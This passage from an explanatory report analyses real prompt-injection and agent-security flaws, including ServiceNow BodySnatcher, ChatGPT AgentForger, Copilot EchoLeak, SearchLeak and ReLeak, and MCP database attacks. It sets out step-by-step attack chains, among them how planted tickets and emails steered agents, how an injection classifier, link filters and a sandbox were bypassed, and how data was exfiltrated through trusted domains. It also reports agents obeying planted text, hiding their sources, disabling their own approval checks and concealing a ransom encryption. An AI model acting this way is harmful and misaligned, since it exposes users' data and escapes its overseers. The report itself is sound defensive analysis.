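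An agent could run outside testing as long as it was active and the user had permission to run it. A company could therefore be exposed through an agent it had never offered to anyone. AppOmni writes that people generally believed the company first had to deploy the agent to a chat channel with Now Assist enabled.

ServiceNow supplied one such agent, the Record Management agent, as an example. One of its tools could create a record in any table, and ServiceNow stores both user accounts and role assignments as records. The agent and the administrator role had the same identifiers on every customer's system, so an attacker could prepare the attack without having seen the target.

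Costello's demonstration went as follows:

1. The attacker sends a message to the Virtual Agent API with the shared secret and an administrator's email address. ServiceNow links the conversation to the administrator's account.
2. The message names the hidden topic and the Record Management agent. It asks, in ordinary English, for a new user account and then for the administrator role to go with it.
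3. The agent asks for confirmation before creating the account. The attacker can't see the question but sends an approval anyway.
4. The agent creates the account and asks for confirmation again before assigning the role. The attacker sends the same approval.
5. The attacker sets a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logs in as an administrator.

The one-way connection, which had made the support-desk deception weak, was no longer much of an obstacle. ServiceNow gives each new account an identifier, which the agent needs to assign the role. The attacker couldn't see this identifier, so Costello asked the agent to create the account and assign the role in a single request. Having created the account, the agent could supply the missing identifier itself.

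The agent also needed no special permissions of its own. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, an agent runs by default with the roles of the person who starts it. This is usually safer than giving a connector one powerful account for everybody, as in the ticket assistant described earlier, but it protects a company only if the platform correctly identifies that person. Here the agent became a confused deputy because ServiceNow had attached an administrator's identity to a stranger's request.

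MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That label fits the agent better than it fits the impersonation. An example agent that could create tickets but not users or role assignments would have been far less useful to the attacker.

### Why human confirmation failed

The two requests for confirmation were a deliberate safeguard. The Record Management agent's tool paused before both changes because it was in "supervised" mode, in which a human must approve an action before the tool performs it. ServiceNow lets companies choose this mode for a tool, and its *Add tools and information to an AI agent* suggests it for sensitive or critical actions.

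The agent asked for confirmation in the same conversation the attacker was using and accepted the answer from there. Costello waited eight to ten seconds for the agent to reach the question, then sent a short approval. ServiceNow treated the approval as the administrator's because it had already linked the conversation to the administrator's account. The confirmation step did not verify who was approving the action.

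Costello had good reason to recommend supervised mode against a different attack, which AppOmni described in research from November 2025. A user with few permissions plants instructions in a ticket, and an administrator later asks an agent to categorise it. The agent reads the instructions and has a more powerful agent copy text from a confidential ticket into the attacker's own. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. ServiceNow said the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation.

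That attack involves a real administrator, who could notice and refuse if the agent asks permission to change an unrelated ticket. In BodySnatcher, the administrator isn't part of the conversation, so only the attacker can answer.

Confirmation could have helped only if it reached the administrator by a route the attacker didn't control, such as a separate, logged-in session. AppOmni proposes stopping the attack earlier by requiring multi-factor authentication when ServiceNow links an outside person to an account. It warns that changing the relevant setting isn't enough, because the linking script must also carry out the check.

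Requiring everyone to log in through a company's central login system (single sign-on) would stop the attacker's new account from using an ordinary password. But AppOmni argues that an attacker could tell the agent to allow direct logins again, or to create an interface that needs no login. It doesn't demonstrate either, but both are plausible for an agent that can create records in any table with an administrator's permissions.

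### The fix and the severity

AppOmni reported the flaw to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October for most of the systems it hosts, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, and provided patches for customers who run their own. The details became public in January 2026, and the CVE record appeared on the 12th.

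ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the Record Management agent. AppOmni points out that these changes stop this attack, but that customers may have made similar mistakes in providers and agents they built themselves. It recommends reviewing agents before deployment and switching off those no longer in use. ServiceNow's management tool marks agents as dormant after 90 days without use.

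The CVE record lists a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10 for the flaw, with the highest ratings for damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Those ratings are hard to reconcile with a "relatively minimal" risk unless they reflect what the agents could do. The score therefore probably measures the flaw as amplified by the agents, so applying it to the shared secret and the email check alone would be misleading.

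ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, and no victim is publicly known. CISA's assessment in the CVE record, dated January 2026, also lists no exploitation. But an attack could have been easy to overlook. Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs don't show whether someone has impersonated the user. An investigator would have to notice other signs, such as an unfamiliar internet address or a new administrator account with an outside email address.

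AppOmni calls BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". It also sells a product that monitors ServiceNow's AI agents and blocks attacks on them, which it launched on 19 November 2025, after ServiceNow had fixed the flaw but before the details became public (AppOmni, 2025). This commercial interest is a reason for caution about the "most severe" claim, but it doesn't undermine the technical findings, since ServiceNow fixed the flaw and credited Costello with finding it.

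Accounts also differ on how many companies were exposed. Costello told TechInformed that all ServiceNow customers were at risk, because ServiceNow gave every customer the agent by default. According to AppOmni's own account, the example agents arrive when a customer installs the Now Assist AI application, which would mean that only some ServiceNow customers were exposed. AppOmni also reports that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use Now Assist and Virtual Agent.

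OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18885* (2026) describes a later code injection flaw in the same platform, published in August 2026, that could let someone without a login run their own code on ServiceNow. It received the maximum score of 10. ServiceNow published four flaws that day, including this one, and three were critical, as Techzine's *ServiceNow patches four vulnerabilities in the Now Platform and AI Platform* reports. The record lists the product as "ServiceNow AI Platform", but the description mentions no agent or model, so the product's name is a poor guide to whether AI played a part. This conventional flaw could give outsiders at least as much power as the earlier one, without any help from an agent.

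### An edit permission in Google's Dialogflow CX

In July 2026, researchers described two more cases in which seemingly modest access gave an attacker control of AI agents. The first involved Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud service that companies use to build customer-service chatbots.

Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) traces the problem to Code Blocks, a feature that lets developers write short Python programs that run during a chatbot's conversations, for example to check what a customer has typed. To add one, a developer needs permission to update the chatbot's playbooks, which structure its conversations. A company can grant that permission for a single chatbot.

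Google ran this code in an environment that the customer could neither see nor control. All the chatbots that used Code Blocks in a customer's Google Cloud project shared one environment, and any Code Block could overwrite the file that ran all the others. An attacker with permission to edit one chatbot could replace that file with a modified version, and the attacker's code would then run whenever any of those chatbots used a Code Block.

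The modified file could read whole conversations and send them to an outside server. It could also make a chatbot display a message the attacker chose, such as a request to log in again, and collect the password the customer typed. The attacker could then restore the original Code Block, so the chatbot's settings looked normal while the modified file kept running. Google's logs did not record the overwritten file or the inserted code.

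Varonis also found that the environment had unrestricted internet access. Google offers customers a feature that stops data from leaving protected services, but the Code Blocks ran outside that protection. An attacker could therefore send stolen conversations out even if a company had set up the feature for its chatbot.

The attacker took over existing chatbots rather than creating new ones, and did not need to manipulate a model because the inserted code could write the replies. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attacker also needed the edit permission, which in practice means a malicious insider or someone who had broken into a developer's account.

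Similar isolation failures could affect any service that runs several programs in one shared environment. The AI made this one more useful to an attacker because customers tell support chatbots private things and are likely to believe a chatbot that asks them to log in again. Permission to edit a chatbot also allowed someone to run code alongside every other chatbot in the project, and the main mistake was to treat it as permission only to change the chatbot's wording.

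INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records another flaw in Dialogflow's playbooks. A missing permission check let users with certain roles import a malicious playbook and potentially take over the entire Google Cloud project. The flaw received a score of 9.4, and Google patched it in March 2026. The Code Blocks flaw received no CVE number, although Varonis calls it critical, so a count of CVE records would miss it.

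Varonis reported the Code Blocks flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the work in June. Google told Axios that it knew of no compromised customers and that customers didn't need to do anything (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026). Varonis also knew of no attacks, but it writes that both companies recommend checking for suspicious playbook updates. The check is worthwhile because an unexpected update can appear in the logs, even though the overwritten file couldn't.

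### A link that built an agent in ChatGPT

The second case did involve creating a new agent. OpenAI's Workspace Agents can connect to services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive, act in them, and run on a schedule. A user builds one by describing it to ChatGPT, then chooses which actions need approval and when the agent goes live.

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, found that a web link could contain the first message of that conversation. When a logged-in user clicked the link, the page sent the message automatically. An attacker could therefore put instructions for building an agent in a link to the genuine ChatGPT site and send it to an employee. Zenity called the attack AgentForger.

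The employee needed access to Workspace Agents and at least one service already connected to ChatGPT. The builder followed the attacker's instructions, created the agent and attached the employee's existing connections, so no new consent screen appeared. It also changed Outlook's approval setting to "Never ask", which removed the check on actions such as sending email.

The builder then published the agent and set up staggered hourly schedules so that it ran every five minutes. It also started a preview, which ran the agent on the employee's real accounts. At each run, the agent checked the employee's inbox for messages from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them and emailed back the results. The attacker could keep sending new tasks without the employee clicking anything else.

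In a follow-up demonstration, Zenity Labs had the agent map an organisation's people and projects. The agent found a board presentation, a list of employees with their pay, and a password in a Slack message. It also used the employee's account to send colleagues a Teams message with a link to a fake login page. These were tests, and Zenity reports no real victims.

The flaw is a form of cross-site request forgery, which Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had imagined as a way to attack an assistant's memory. Zenity argues that this attack forges an entire agent, whereas a traditional one forges a single request. The comparison is fair if the traditional request does something limited. Here one click gave the attacker an agent that could choose its own steps across several services and keep working after the employee closed the page.

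At ServiceNow, the attacker got past the approval step by answering the agent's questions. Here, the attacker's first message told the builder to stop the agent from asking for approval. Both systems treated the attacker as the legitimate user and let the person requesting an action also control the check on it.

Zenity reported AgentForger on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions, which closes the route Zenity used. Zenity also lists a second cause, that the builder could change approval settings in response to ordinary text, but describes no fix for it. If the builder still works this way, an attacker who finds another way to put text into the conversation could switch off the approvals again.

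## Microsoft 365 Copilot: small web flaws joined to prompt injection

AgentForger worked because ChatGPT automatically sent a message that an attacker had put in a link. Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar weakness, which researchers made public in June 2026. In that case, the attacker used the link to search an employee's mail and files and send out the results.

Microsoft 365 is an office suite that includes Outlook for email and calendars, Teams for chat and meetings, OneDrive for a person's own files, and SharePoint for internal websites and shared document libraries. Copilot is the suite's AI assistant. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, a common interface to the suite's data, and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia,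 2025) lists the mailbox, OneDrive, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history among the places Copilot searches.

Copilot searches with the employee's own permissions, so one employee can't use it to read another's mailbox, but it can reach everything the employee can, whether or not their job requires it. Any outsider can add text to what Copilot searches by sending the employee an email. This means Copilot meets two conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta by design, and an attacker only has to find a way to get the data out.

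Microsoft had tried to stop stolen data from leaving Copilot, partly with a content security policy (CSP), a list that a website sends to the browser with a page, naming the sites from which the page may load images, scripts and other content. If one of Copilot's answers contains an image stored on an attacker's server that isn't on the list, the browser doesn't request the image, so any stolen text hidden in the image's address never reaches the attacker. However, the browser checks only the servers it contacts itself. If an allowed server then contacts another one, the policy doesn't apply to that second request.

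### How SearchLeak worked

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, a version of Copilot for finding a company's emails, meetings and files. The attack, listed as CVE-2026-42824, uses three flaws in sequence.

The first flaw was in the search link. As on many search pages, the web address could contain the search words, so a link could open a page of results. Copilot passed those words to the model as a prompt, and the model followed any instructions in them. A logged-in victim only had to click the link. It led to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that block links to suspicious sites were unlikely to stop it. In Varonis' demonstration, the link contained instructions for Copilot to find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image.

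The second flaw was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. A model's answer might contain HTML, the code that tells a browser what to put on a page, so Microsoft wrapped each answer in a marker that made the browser display any HTML as plain text. But Copilot shows an answer while the model is still writing it, and it added the marker only at the end. Until then, the browser treated the unfinished answer as part of the page, so it requested the image immediately.

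The content security policy would still have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at an address the user supplies, and its server fetches that picture to analyse it. The attacker used this feature as the third link in the chain. The image in Copilot's answer linked to a Bing search for a picture on the attacker's server, with the stolen subject line as part of the picture's address. The browser contacted Bing to load the image, and Bing then requested the picture from the attacker's server, which logged the address and the stolen text in it.

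Even a subject line can expose sensitive information, and the one in Varonis' example contained a security code. Many services email one-time login codes and password reset links, and an attacker who reads one in time can take over the account.

None of the three flaws would have been much use to an attacker alone. The link could start a search the victim hadn't asked for, but only the victim would have seen the results. The timing gap briefly let HTML take effect, but an attacker needed some way to get HTML into the answer. Bing would fetch a picture for anyone, but Bing had no private data to put in the picture's address. Together, the flaws let an outsider with no account choose what to look for in an employee's mail, calendar and files, and receive the answer after the employee clicked once.

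Varonis writes that each link in the chain was necessary. This is true of the chain as built, but an attacker could replace the first link with any other way of getting instructions to Copilot, such as an email.

According to The Hacker News (2026), server-side request forgery and this kind of timing gap are old classes of bug that prompt injection makes reachable again. The timing gap was in Copilot's own interface, which was new code, so its developers had repeated a known mistake. Bing's image search is older, and arguably it had no flaw, since an image search has to fetch images. It only requested an address on the public internet, whereas the forged requests in the TicketOracle experiment reached a private program inside the server. The image search became dangerous once Microsoft listed Bing as a trusted site for a page full of private data, much as Tymshare's compiler became dangerous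 when the engineers gave it a new permission.

Without Copilot, the same link would at most have filled in a search box and shown the victim some results, so the AI greatly amplified these weaknesses. Varonis presents SearchLeak as a research demonstration and names no victims.

### EchoLeak: one email and no click

A year earlier, an attack called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) had reached Copilot through an email. Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, discovered it in January 2025, and Ravia's report is the company's own account. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later wrote a case study, *EchoLeak*, from public information, without reproducing the attack.

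The employee had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, but didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. Retrieval systems often split a long text into pieces and compare each piece with the question separately. So to make retrieval more likely, Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on subjects that employees commonly ask about, such as leave and the hiring process, and repeated the instructions in each section.

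The email then had to get past several safeguards:

- **The injection filter.** Microsoft used a classifier to spot prompt injection in incoming text. Aim Labs worded the instructions as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the email looked like ordinary office correspondence.
- **The link filter.** Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but recognised only the most common way of writing them. Less common forms got through. The same gap applied to images, which a browser loads without a click.
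- **The content security policy.** Aim Labs went through the permitted sites, looking for one that would fetch an outside address. A SharePoint feature did so, but only if the victim had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Teams service that fetches web content for previews had no such condition.
- **Source references.** Copilot would normally have named the email as a source. The email asked its "recipient" not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot obeyed.

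The victim would have seen at most a broken image, while the Teams service delivered the stolen text to the attacker.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the company directed the model to use data from inside it. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more powerful program to reach protected files, which is the problem Hardy called the confused deputy.

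EchoLeak could take only what was already in Copilot's context, such as the conversation so far and the material it had retrieved for the employee's question. The attacker had to wait and see what that would be. SearchLeak required a click, but it let the attacker write the search.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world attack of its kind and write that earlier prompt injection was largely theoretical. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended version of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products. The method was familiar, but EchoLeak seems to have been new in working against such a widely used product without the victim having to click or point the assistant at the attacker's text. It was "real-world" in the sense that it worked on a real product, but Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers had been affected.

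### What Microsoft's fixes changed

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, and customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that the company began removing embedded images and the less common link forms from incoming outside content. It also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. These changes made it harder to attack Copilot by email, but neither would have stopped SearchLeak, because its instructions arrived in a link and the stolen data left through Bing instead of Teams.

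Bing could have attracted attention sooner, because Ravia's report had included the policy's list of permitted image sites. The list had 29 different entries, and several of them, including those for SharePoint, Teams and Bing, allowed every server under a domain. So a year before SearchLeak, Aim Labs had published both the general method and a list of places to try it. Microsoft may have reviewed the other sites after EchoLeak and missed Bing's image search, or it may have closed only the routes that Aim Labs reported. Either way, Copilot's page still treated Microsoft's own sites as safe destinations, although some of them would pass data on to anyone.

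In December 2026, after SearchLeak, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three more attacks on Copilot that required no click. The work came from Cato AI Labs, which was called Aim Labs until the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives the routes and dates. Each attack began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved when an employee asked an ordinary work question.

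| Attack | How the instructions arrived | How the data left | When Microsoft fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Image request through a Teams service | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link that the victim clicked | Image request through Bing | Before 15 June 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Program that Copilot ran | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | Email | Link in a document that Copilot created | 11 November 2026 |
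| ReLeak, images | Email | Image request through Bing | 15 November 2026 |

Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, weeks after SearchLeak became public. The image attack may have used a different Bing feature from SearchLeak or reached the same one in a new way. Either way, attackers could still use Bing to get data out of Copilot for months after Microsoft fixed SearchLeak.

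The other two ReLeak attacks used newer Copilot features. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and an attacker could make it save a file containing a link with stolen data in the address. The data leaked when Microsoft's background software later processed the file. Copilot can also write and run short Python programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no network access. The researchers bypassed that restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. Even a perfect content security policy would not have stopped either attack, because the data didn't leave through the employee's browser.

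Researchers found more ways to attack Copilot in the summer of 2026. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, describes an attack by the security company Rubrik that began when a user asked Copilot about a malicious document. The attacker could then send Copilot new prompts, read the answers and decide what to ask next. Lahav calls ChatMate the first documented attack of this type. AgentForger had given an attacker similar two-way control a month earlier, but through a newly built agent rather than the victim's own chat. In August, Varonis reported another attack, CoSnitch, which used malicious links and false entries in Copilot's long-term memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft fixed that on its servers too.

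Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year after EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from this view, but the dates in the table largely support it. However, researchers had to find a new way in or a new way to get data out each time, and no real victims of EchoLeak or ReLeak are known. Microsoft's fixes blocked particular attack chains but did not stop Copilot from following instructions in text written by strangers. The injection filter that failed against EchoLeak also failed against all three ReLeak attacks.

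Broader fixes were available. Varonis recommends neutralising HTML when the browser displays it, and checking every permitted site for services that fetch addresses supplied by users. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot should by default ignore outside emails when it answers questions about internal matters, which would have stopped EchoLeak whatever its wording. This would make Copilot less useful to a salesperson, for example, whose most important information may be in emails from customers. It wouldn't have stopped SearchLeak, whose instructions arrived as the employee's own search.

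Reddy and Gujral also include a table of which defences would block which steps of the attack. According to the table, a strict content security policy would stop the theft, but marking outside text as untrusted would not be enough on its own. They describe the entries as results "in our tests", yet elsewhere they write that they ran no experiments, so the entries are best read as reasoned predictions.

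### Critical, 6.5 or 7.5?

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own severity scale, which is separate from CVSS, as The Next Web explains. Microsoft's CVSS score for the flaw was only 6.5 (medium), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a government catalogue of known flaws, gave it 7.5 (high). Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* attributes the difference to the victim's click. Microsoft counted the click as required user action, while the NVD assessed the flaw as requiring none.

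The arithmetic shows how much depends on that answer. CVSS version 3.1 adds a number for how easy a flaw is to exploit to a number for the damage it does. For a flaw that an attacker can use over a network, without special difficulty and without an account, the first number is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × U

where U is 0.85 if no user has to do anything and 0.62 if someone does. The result is about 3.9 or 2.8. A serious loss of confidential data, with no other damage, adds 3.6. The unrounded totals are 7.48 and 6.43, and because CVSS always rounds up, they become 7.5 and 6.5. The disagreement about the click is therefore enough by itself to produce both published scores.

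Microsoft's answer fits the facts better, because nothing happens in SearchLeak until the victim clicks. But CVSS 3.1 doesn't distinguish between kinds of user action, so requiring a click on a genuine Microsoft link lowers the score as much as requiring a much less likely action, such as installing a stranger's program.

EchoLeak also has two scores, 9.3 and 7.5, both shown in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The 7.5 score is based on the assumptions that the victim does nothing, although the victim has to ask Copilot a question, and that the damage stays within the flawed component. Changing only the second assumption would raise the score to 8.6. That assumption is hard to judge for an exploit chain because it depends on what counts as the flawed component. If it is Copilot, the damage spreads to the mailbox and SharePoint, but if it is Microsoft 365 as a whole, the damage stays inside.

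SearchLeak at least received one CVE number for the whole chain. If Microsoft had scored the three flaws separately, the one in Bing's image search would probably have rated very low, since it reveals nothing private by itself. But even a score for the whole chain leaves out what an attacker can do next. The 7.5 and 6.5 calculated above don't include data that an attacker might change or delete in another service using a stolen login code.

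The disagreement over the score had little practical effect because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw. It would matter more for software that customers have to update themselves. A company that urgently repairs every flaw scored 7 or above would rush to fix one like SearchLeak if it used the NVD's score, but could delay the repair if it used Microsoft's.

### Files shared too widely

CVSS scores also don't reflect how much an employee can read, which in many companies is more than anyone intended. Suppose a personnel manager saved a spreadsheet of salaries to SharePoint and shared it with the whole company, because that was quicker than naming the people who needed it. Nobody else knew the file existed. Years later, a new employee asks Copilot what sales managers earn, and Copilot finds the spreadsheet and answers. There is no attacker and no software flaw, and the employee has had permission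 to open the file since their first day.

Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list* describes overshared document libraries, abandoned project sites and old links shared with outsiders that often went unnoticed until someone searched for them. It reports that many small IT teams thought they could clean these up after introducing Copilot.

Such files are hard to find by hand. Permissions can apply to a site, a folder, a single file or a link, and a person may have access through a group that belongs to another group. An administrator can look up who may open a given document. Finding every document that a given employee shouldn't be able to open is much more work, because the administrator has to check each one and know who needs it, and the person who shared it may have left the company.

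Without Copilot, the new employee could still open the spreadsheet, and an ordinary SharePoint search might list it if they typed the right words. Copilot inherits the careless permission and amplifies it by making it easier to take advantage of. An employee can ask in their own words, without knowing the file's name or location, and Copilot can combine details from several documents. This argument is based on how the tool works. The research on SearchLeak and EchoLeak didn't measure how many unnecessary files a typical employee can reach, and the number probably varies greatly between companies.

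Oversharing also makes an attack like SearchLeak more damaging. Dor Yardeni, Varonis' director of cybersecurity research, told eSecurity Planet (*SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*) that the attack could reach "everything the user can access". Varonis' examples include salary information, earnings reports and acquisition plans. An outsider wouldn't normally know that a salary spreadsheet exists, but Copilot would find it for them. Oversharing also gives the attacker many more possible victims. If the whole company can open a file that only four people need, the attacker could get it through any employee who clicks the link, instead of needing one of those four to click.

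Correcting old permissions would reduce both risks, and it is worth doing even if Microsoft fixes every flaw in Copilot. Hiding a sensitive site from Copilot would be quicker, but anyone with permission could still open its files directly. Neither measure protects the mailbox. In Varonis' demonstration, the security code was in the victim's own email, which the victim had permission to read.

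## Databases connected to agents through the Model Context Protocol

Copilot searches with the permissions of the employee who asks the question, but an agent that works with a company database often uses the connector's login. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has made such connections easy to set up. Many developers start from a published example, and some of the most widely copied ones had old flaws.

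### What an MCP server does with a tool call

An MCP server is a connector that provides tools to a model. It is often a small program on a developer's own computer. The application forwards the model's tool calls to the server, where ordinary code called a handler carries them out.

Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes the handler in an MCP server that Anthropic published for PostgreSQL databases. The handler takes the SQL command from the tool call, borrows an open connection to the database, runs the command and returns the result as text. Every command runs under the same database login, chosen when the server was set up, whether the model wrote the command for a developer, for a customer or in response to a sentence in a support ticket.

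The protocol does little to limit this. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the protocol leaves most security to individual servers, including checks on input and on what each tool may do. Its standard method for controlling who may connect is optional.

As with the ticket assistant described earlier, a model can treat a stored record as an instruction. A support worker would ignore a ticket that asked for the company's access keys, but a model may call a tool to fetch them.

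### SQLite: a stolen place in the queue

SQLite is a small database that stores its data in a single file. Anthropic published an MCP server for it as sample code, with a notice that it was not meant for production use. According to Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, developers had copied the code more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it on 29 May 2025.

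The server inserted unchecked text into SQL commands, the mistake behind ordinary SQL injection. Trend Micro's example is a company whose customers submit tickets through a web form. The company screens "pending" tickets for prompt injection, and an AI agent later works through those marked "open". The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker submits a ticket whose text ends the SQL command early and adds another command. The original command stores a harmless ticket.
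2. The added command stores a further ticket containing instructions for the agent. It marks this ticket "open", so the ticket skips the screening.
3. A support worker or an automated process asks the agent to go through the open tickets.
4. The model follows the planted instructions and uses its email tool to send a file of customer data to the attacker.

The SQL injection, an old flaw, let the attacker bypass the screening and put instructions where the company trusted them. The agent then let the attacker use the company's email, which tampering with the database alone would not have allowed.

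The attacker needs the SQL injection only because the company screens its tickets. If the agent read new tickets directly, an attacker could put the same instructions in an ordinary ticket. Trend Micro constructed the example and names no victims.

Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June 2025. Anthropic replied that the code was an archived demonstration and therefore "out of scope", and planned no patch. That is reasonable for sample code that carries a warning, but it meant everyone who had copied the code had to fix their own version.

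Trend Micro's suggested fix is only partial. It lets the handler accept values separately from the SQL command, and it rejects any command containing a semicolon, which separates SQL commands. But passing values separately is optional. If the model writes a customer's text directly into the command, the semicolon check is the only protection left, and it would also reject harmless tickets that contain semicolons.

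The problem also occurs outside sample code. Akamai found SQL injection in an MCP server from the database company StarTree. StarTree added an option to require a login, which makes the flaw harder to reach, but the flaw is still in the code.

### Supabase: a login exempt from the rules

Supabase provides PostgreSQL databases to app developers, many of whom work alone. Its databases can use row-level security, rules that limit which rows of a table each login can see. For example, a rule might let customers read only their own tickets.

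*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) explains an attack that the security company General Analysis demonstrated in 2025 on an agent connected to a Supabase database through MCP. A developer asks the AI agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains an attacker's instructions to read a private table of access tokens and post its contents as a new message in the same ticket. If the agent obeys, the attacker can read the tokens by opening the ticket.

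Pomerium, which sells access-control software, describes the three database logins involved:

| Who | What the login allows |
|---|---|
| Customer | Creating their own tickets and messages |
| Human support worker | Reading and answering tickets, but not opening sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent | Running any SQL command on any table, regardless of row-level security |

The demonstration's designers had restricted the support workers who normally handle tickets, so even a worker who wanted to obey the ticket couldn't have done so. They then connected the tickets to an agent without those restrictions.

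Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that MCP does not "bypass" row-level security, which remains "fully enforced", but acknowledges that the agent in the demonstration had higher privileges. The objection is technically correct because the database applied its rules, which exempt the agent's login. As with Tymshare's compiler, the system checked whether the program had permission, but not whether the person behind the request did.

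Supabase had tried to prevent such attacks by surrounding query results with warnings telling the model not to follow any commands in the results. It tested these warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous text. It concluded that these methods reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and now advises developers never to connect an agent to real customer data. That advice may be hard to follow, because Supabase says many of these developers build directly on their live databases. It also says that no customer has reported a data leak through MCP.

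Willison points out that most data theft through MCP depends on a user combining several servers, whereas Supabase's server met all three conditions of the lethal trifecta by itself. The agent moved the stolen data within the database, from a private table to one the attacker could read, so a filter on emails or web requests would not have stopped it. Read-only access would have prevented this transfer.

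Supabase's current documentation recommends limiting the server to a single project, because otherwise it can access every project in the developer's account.

### Return-to-tool: three attacks through approved tools

In 2026 Trend Micro's AI security division, TrendAI, named this kind of attack "return-to-tool". Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* defines it as indirect prompt injection that makes an agent use its authorised tools against the people it serves. The name refers to return-oriented programming, an older technique in which an attacker who can't add code to a program strings together pieces of code already in it.

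Park calls this a new class of attack, but the definition also fits the Supabase demonstration from the year before. Park's other main claim, which is more useful, is that agents make dormant flaws reachable because an agent may run a command that no employee would ever type. Only one of the three scenarios in TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* depends on such a flaw.

#### The read-only database

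Anthropic's MCP server for PostgreSQL was supposed to let a model read a database but not change it. The server ran the model's SQL inside a read-only transaction, where PostgreSQL blocks changes to data, and then rolled the transaction back. However, it accepted several commands at once, and if one of them closed the transaction, the rest ran with the database login's full permissions.

Datadog calls this SQL injection, though it acknowledges that the label may seem surprising for a tool designed to run any SQL it receives. The fix uses a prepared statement, which accepts only one command at a time, so an attacker can't close the transaction and then run another command. This is a slightly unusual use of prepared statements, which normally serve to separate commands from values.

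TrendAI connected the flawed server to an agent that reads support tickets and replies in comments the customer can see. A planted ticket, written to look like an internal procedure, contained instructions to read a table of login tokens and keys, then write the tokens and keys into the ticket's comments, using the old flaw to get around the read-only restriction. The agent did this in two tool calls.

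According to TrendAI, nobody could have exploited the flaw before AI agents, because the application's commands were fixed and no employee would type the necessary sequence by accident. This comparison is fair for a tool that only staff can use. But the agent's normal job was to post replies, so it presumably had a permitted way to write comments. If so, the attacker could have asked the agent to include the tokens in an ordinary reply, without using the old flaw.

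The flaw's history shows how long a fix can take to reach users. A researcher reported it on 27 November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Datadog reported it independently in April 2025 and supplied a patch. Anthropic fixed the source code on 29 May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but the ready-made versions that developers download stayed unpatched. In August, Datadog found that developers were still downloading one of them about 21,000 times a week.

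Another version was available on Docker Hub, a public download service, as an image (a ready-to-run copy). Docker removed the image, which had more than 100,000 downloads, after TrendAI reported the flaw in January 2026. Automated systems often download the same image repeatedly, so the number of exposed databases is unknown. Park writes that the flaw had been public for more than a year, but Datadog published its findings only five months before TrendAI's report to Docker.

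#### Encryption without malware

The next scenario needs no software flaw. A scheduled agent reads new support tickets and gives each one a priority, but it can also change other tables in the database. An attacker plants a ticket that makes the agent encrypt every customer's email address, using the database's encryption function and a passphrase the attacker chose. Customers can then no longer log in or reset their passwords, and the attacker can demand a ransom.

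Finally, the agent sets the ticket's priority and reports only that, because it was instructed not to explain database operations. Antivirus software has nothing to detect, since no malicious program runs. The company might still recover the passphrase from PostgreSQL's log of changes. Managed database services typically keep this log for several days, but a company that runs its own database may lose it within hours.

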